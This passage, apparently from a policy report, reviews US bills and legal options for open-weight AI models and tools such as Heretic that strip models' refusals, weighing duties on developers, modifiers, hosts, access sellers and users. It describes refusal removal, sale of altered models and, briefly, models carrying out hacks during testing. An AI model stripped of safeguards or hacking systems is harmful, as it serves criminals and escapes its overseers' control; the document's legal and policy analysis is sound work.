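| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of advanced models | Would not reach downloaded copies |
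| Senate draft (September) | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe releases | Could stop the original from becoming public |
| House draft (October) | Make it easier to sue AI developers for harm | Could make developers more cautious about publishing weights |

A senator introduced the first of these bills on 21 July with one co-sponsor (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026). The second, which has sponsors from both parties, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). A developer can do this on its own servers, but not for copies that others have downloaded. If the final law covered open-weight models, the duty might therefore amount to a ban on publishing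 them.

The Senate draft would do most to change what developers can publish. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text, and they had in mind the most advanced models, which Reuters attributed to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill might therefore not cover an open-weight model that is several months behind.

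Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports the October proposal on lawsuits. If it became law, a victim would still have to trace the harm to a particular developer, and a court would have to decide how responsible that developer is for a copy someone else deliberately altered.

Chinese models have drawn a separate response. A week after the April demonstration, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened an inquiry into the risks of Chinese models, including open-weight ones (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Restricting models by country of origin would not deal with altered copies of American models such as Llama and Gemma, which producers can make with the same tools.

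Congress may return to these issues soon. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models carried out hacks during testing. Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

### Could a law ban removal tools?

No bill in Congress appears to target tools such as Heretic. The nearest American precedent is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans the distribution of tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The Act probably doesn't cover tools that remove refusals, because refusals don't control access to the model. Anyone with the file can already read and copy every weight.

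A new ban would face a free-speech challenge, and US court rulings offer support to both sides. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption programs, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A narrow ban on tools built to remove refusals might survive on the same reasoning, but a ban on papers that explain how refusals work would be much harder to defend.

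Researchers object on more practical grounds that a ban without exceptions would block their work. It would have stopped OpenAI from removing gpt-oss's refusals to find out how dangerous the model could become, and NCITE from using altered models to brief Congress. An exception for approved laboratories would not cover an independent researcher or a criminal court. The UK's arrangement for authorised testers is workable partly because almost nobody has a lawful reason to own a tool made for child abuse images, whereas many people have lawful reasons to own a model that doesn't refuse.

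A ban might also achieve little. Heretic is already public, so anyone with a copy can pass it on, and its developer told NPR that he is working to keep it available if the large platforms remove altered models. A law could still keep the tool off GitHub and deter companies from building on it. That would reduce casual use and somewhat hinder researchers, but it would hardly affect a determined criminal.

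Restricting open-weight models themselves has met wider opposition. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes an open letter opposing such restrictions that Nvidia organised in July. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after its release, but Anthropic did not. Masnick argues that restricting these models would damage the wider AI industry, and that Anthropic's preferred rules would remove what makes them useful. The arguments should be judged on their merits, although many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights and Anthropic, which has never published any, has an interest in limiting its competitors.

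### Matching duties to control

A legal duty works best when it falls on someone who can carry it out and whom the authorities can find. The table shows how this applies to the people who handle an altered model.

| Person | What they control | Main legal duties now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, testing and the decision to publish | EU duties, and state laws for the largest companies | No control after publication |
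| Modifier | Whether an altered copy exists and who can get it | Licence terms, and the UK offence for some tools | Often anonymous, and well below the EU threshold |
| Host | Listing, search, access and removal | Acting on illegal content after notice | An altered model is rarely illegal in itself |
| Seller of access | Accounts, requests and answers | General criminal and civil law | No specific duty to check customers |
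| User | What they ask for and what they do with the answer | Criminal law | Little evidence when the model runs at home |

Developers have the most control over a model, but only until they publish it. The law can reasonably require them to run tamper tests before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Holding them liable for every later use of a general-purpose model would be excessive, because it would discourage them from publishing at all, including models that hospitals and security teams rely on.

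The people who modify models are directly responsible for removing safeguards, but duties on them are the hardest to enforce. An offence based on purpose, like the UK's, at least covers people who advertise a model for abuse. Requiring everyone who modifies a model to register or test it would mostly burden people who already publish under their own names.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk liability, but hosts have no general duty to search for such content. US law gives hosts broad protection from lawsuits over what their users upload, but since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers the image but not the adapter that produced it, so hosts handle adapters under their own rules.

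Companies that sell access to altered models are the clearest candidates for new duties. Abliteration, for example, runs its altered GLM-5.3 on its own servers, so it could check customers, keep records and block the most dangerous requests. If GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence like earlier GLM models, Abliteration probably needs no further permission from Z.ai, so the licence wouldn't stop it from selling access. Checks would reduce customers' privacy somewhat, and some customers would switch to running a model themselves. But most home computers can't run the largest models, so a duty on sellers would still affect many of the people who could otherwise use those models.

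Criminal law already applies to users who commit fraud, attacks or abuse, whichever model they choose. A new offence of possessing an altered general-purpose model would add little against someone who has committed a serious crime, and it would make many researchers, writers and hobbyists offenders.
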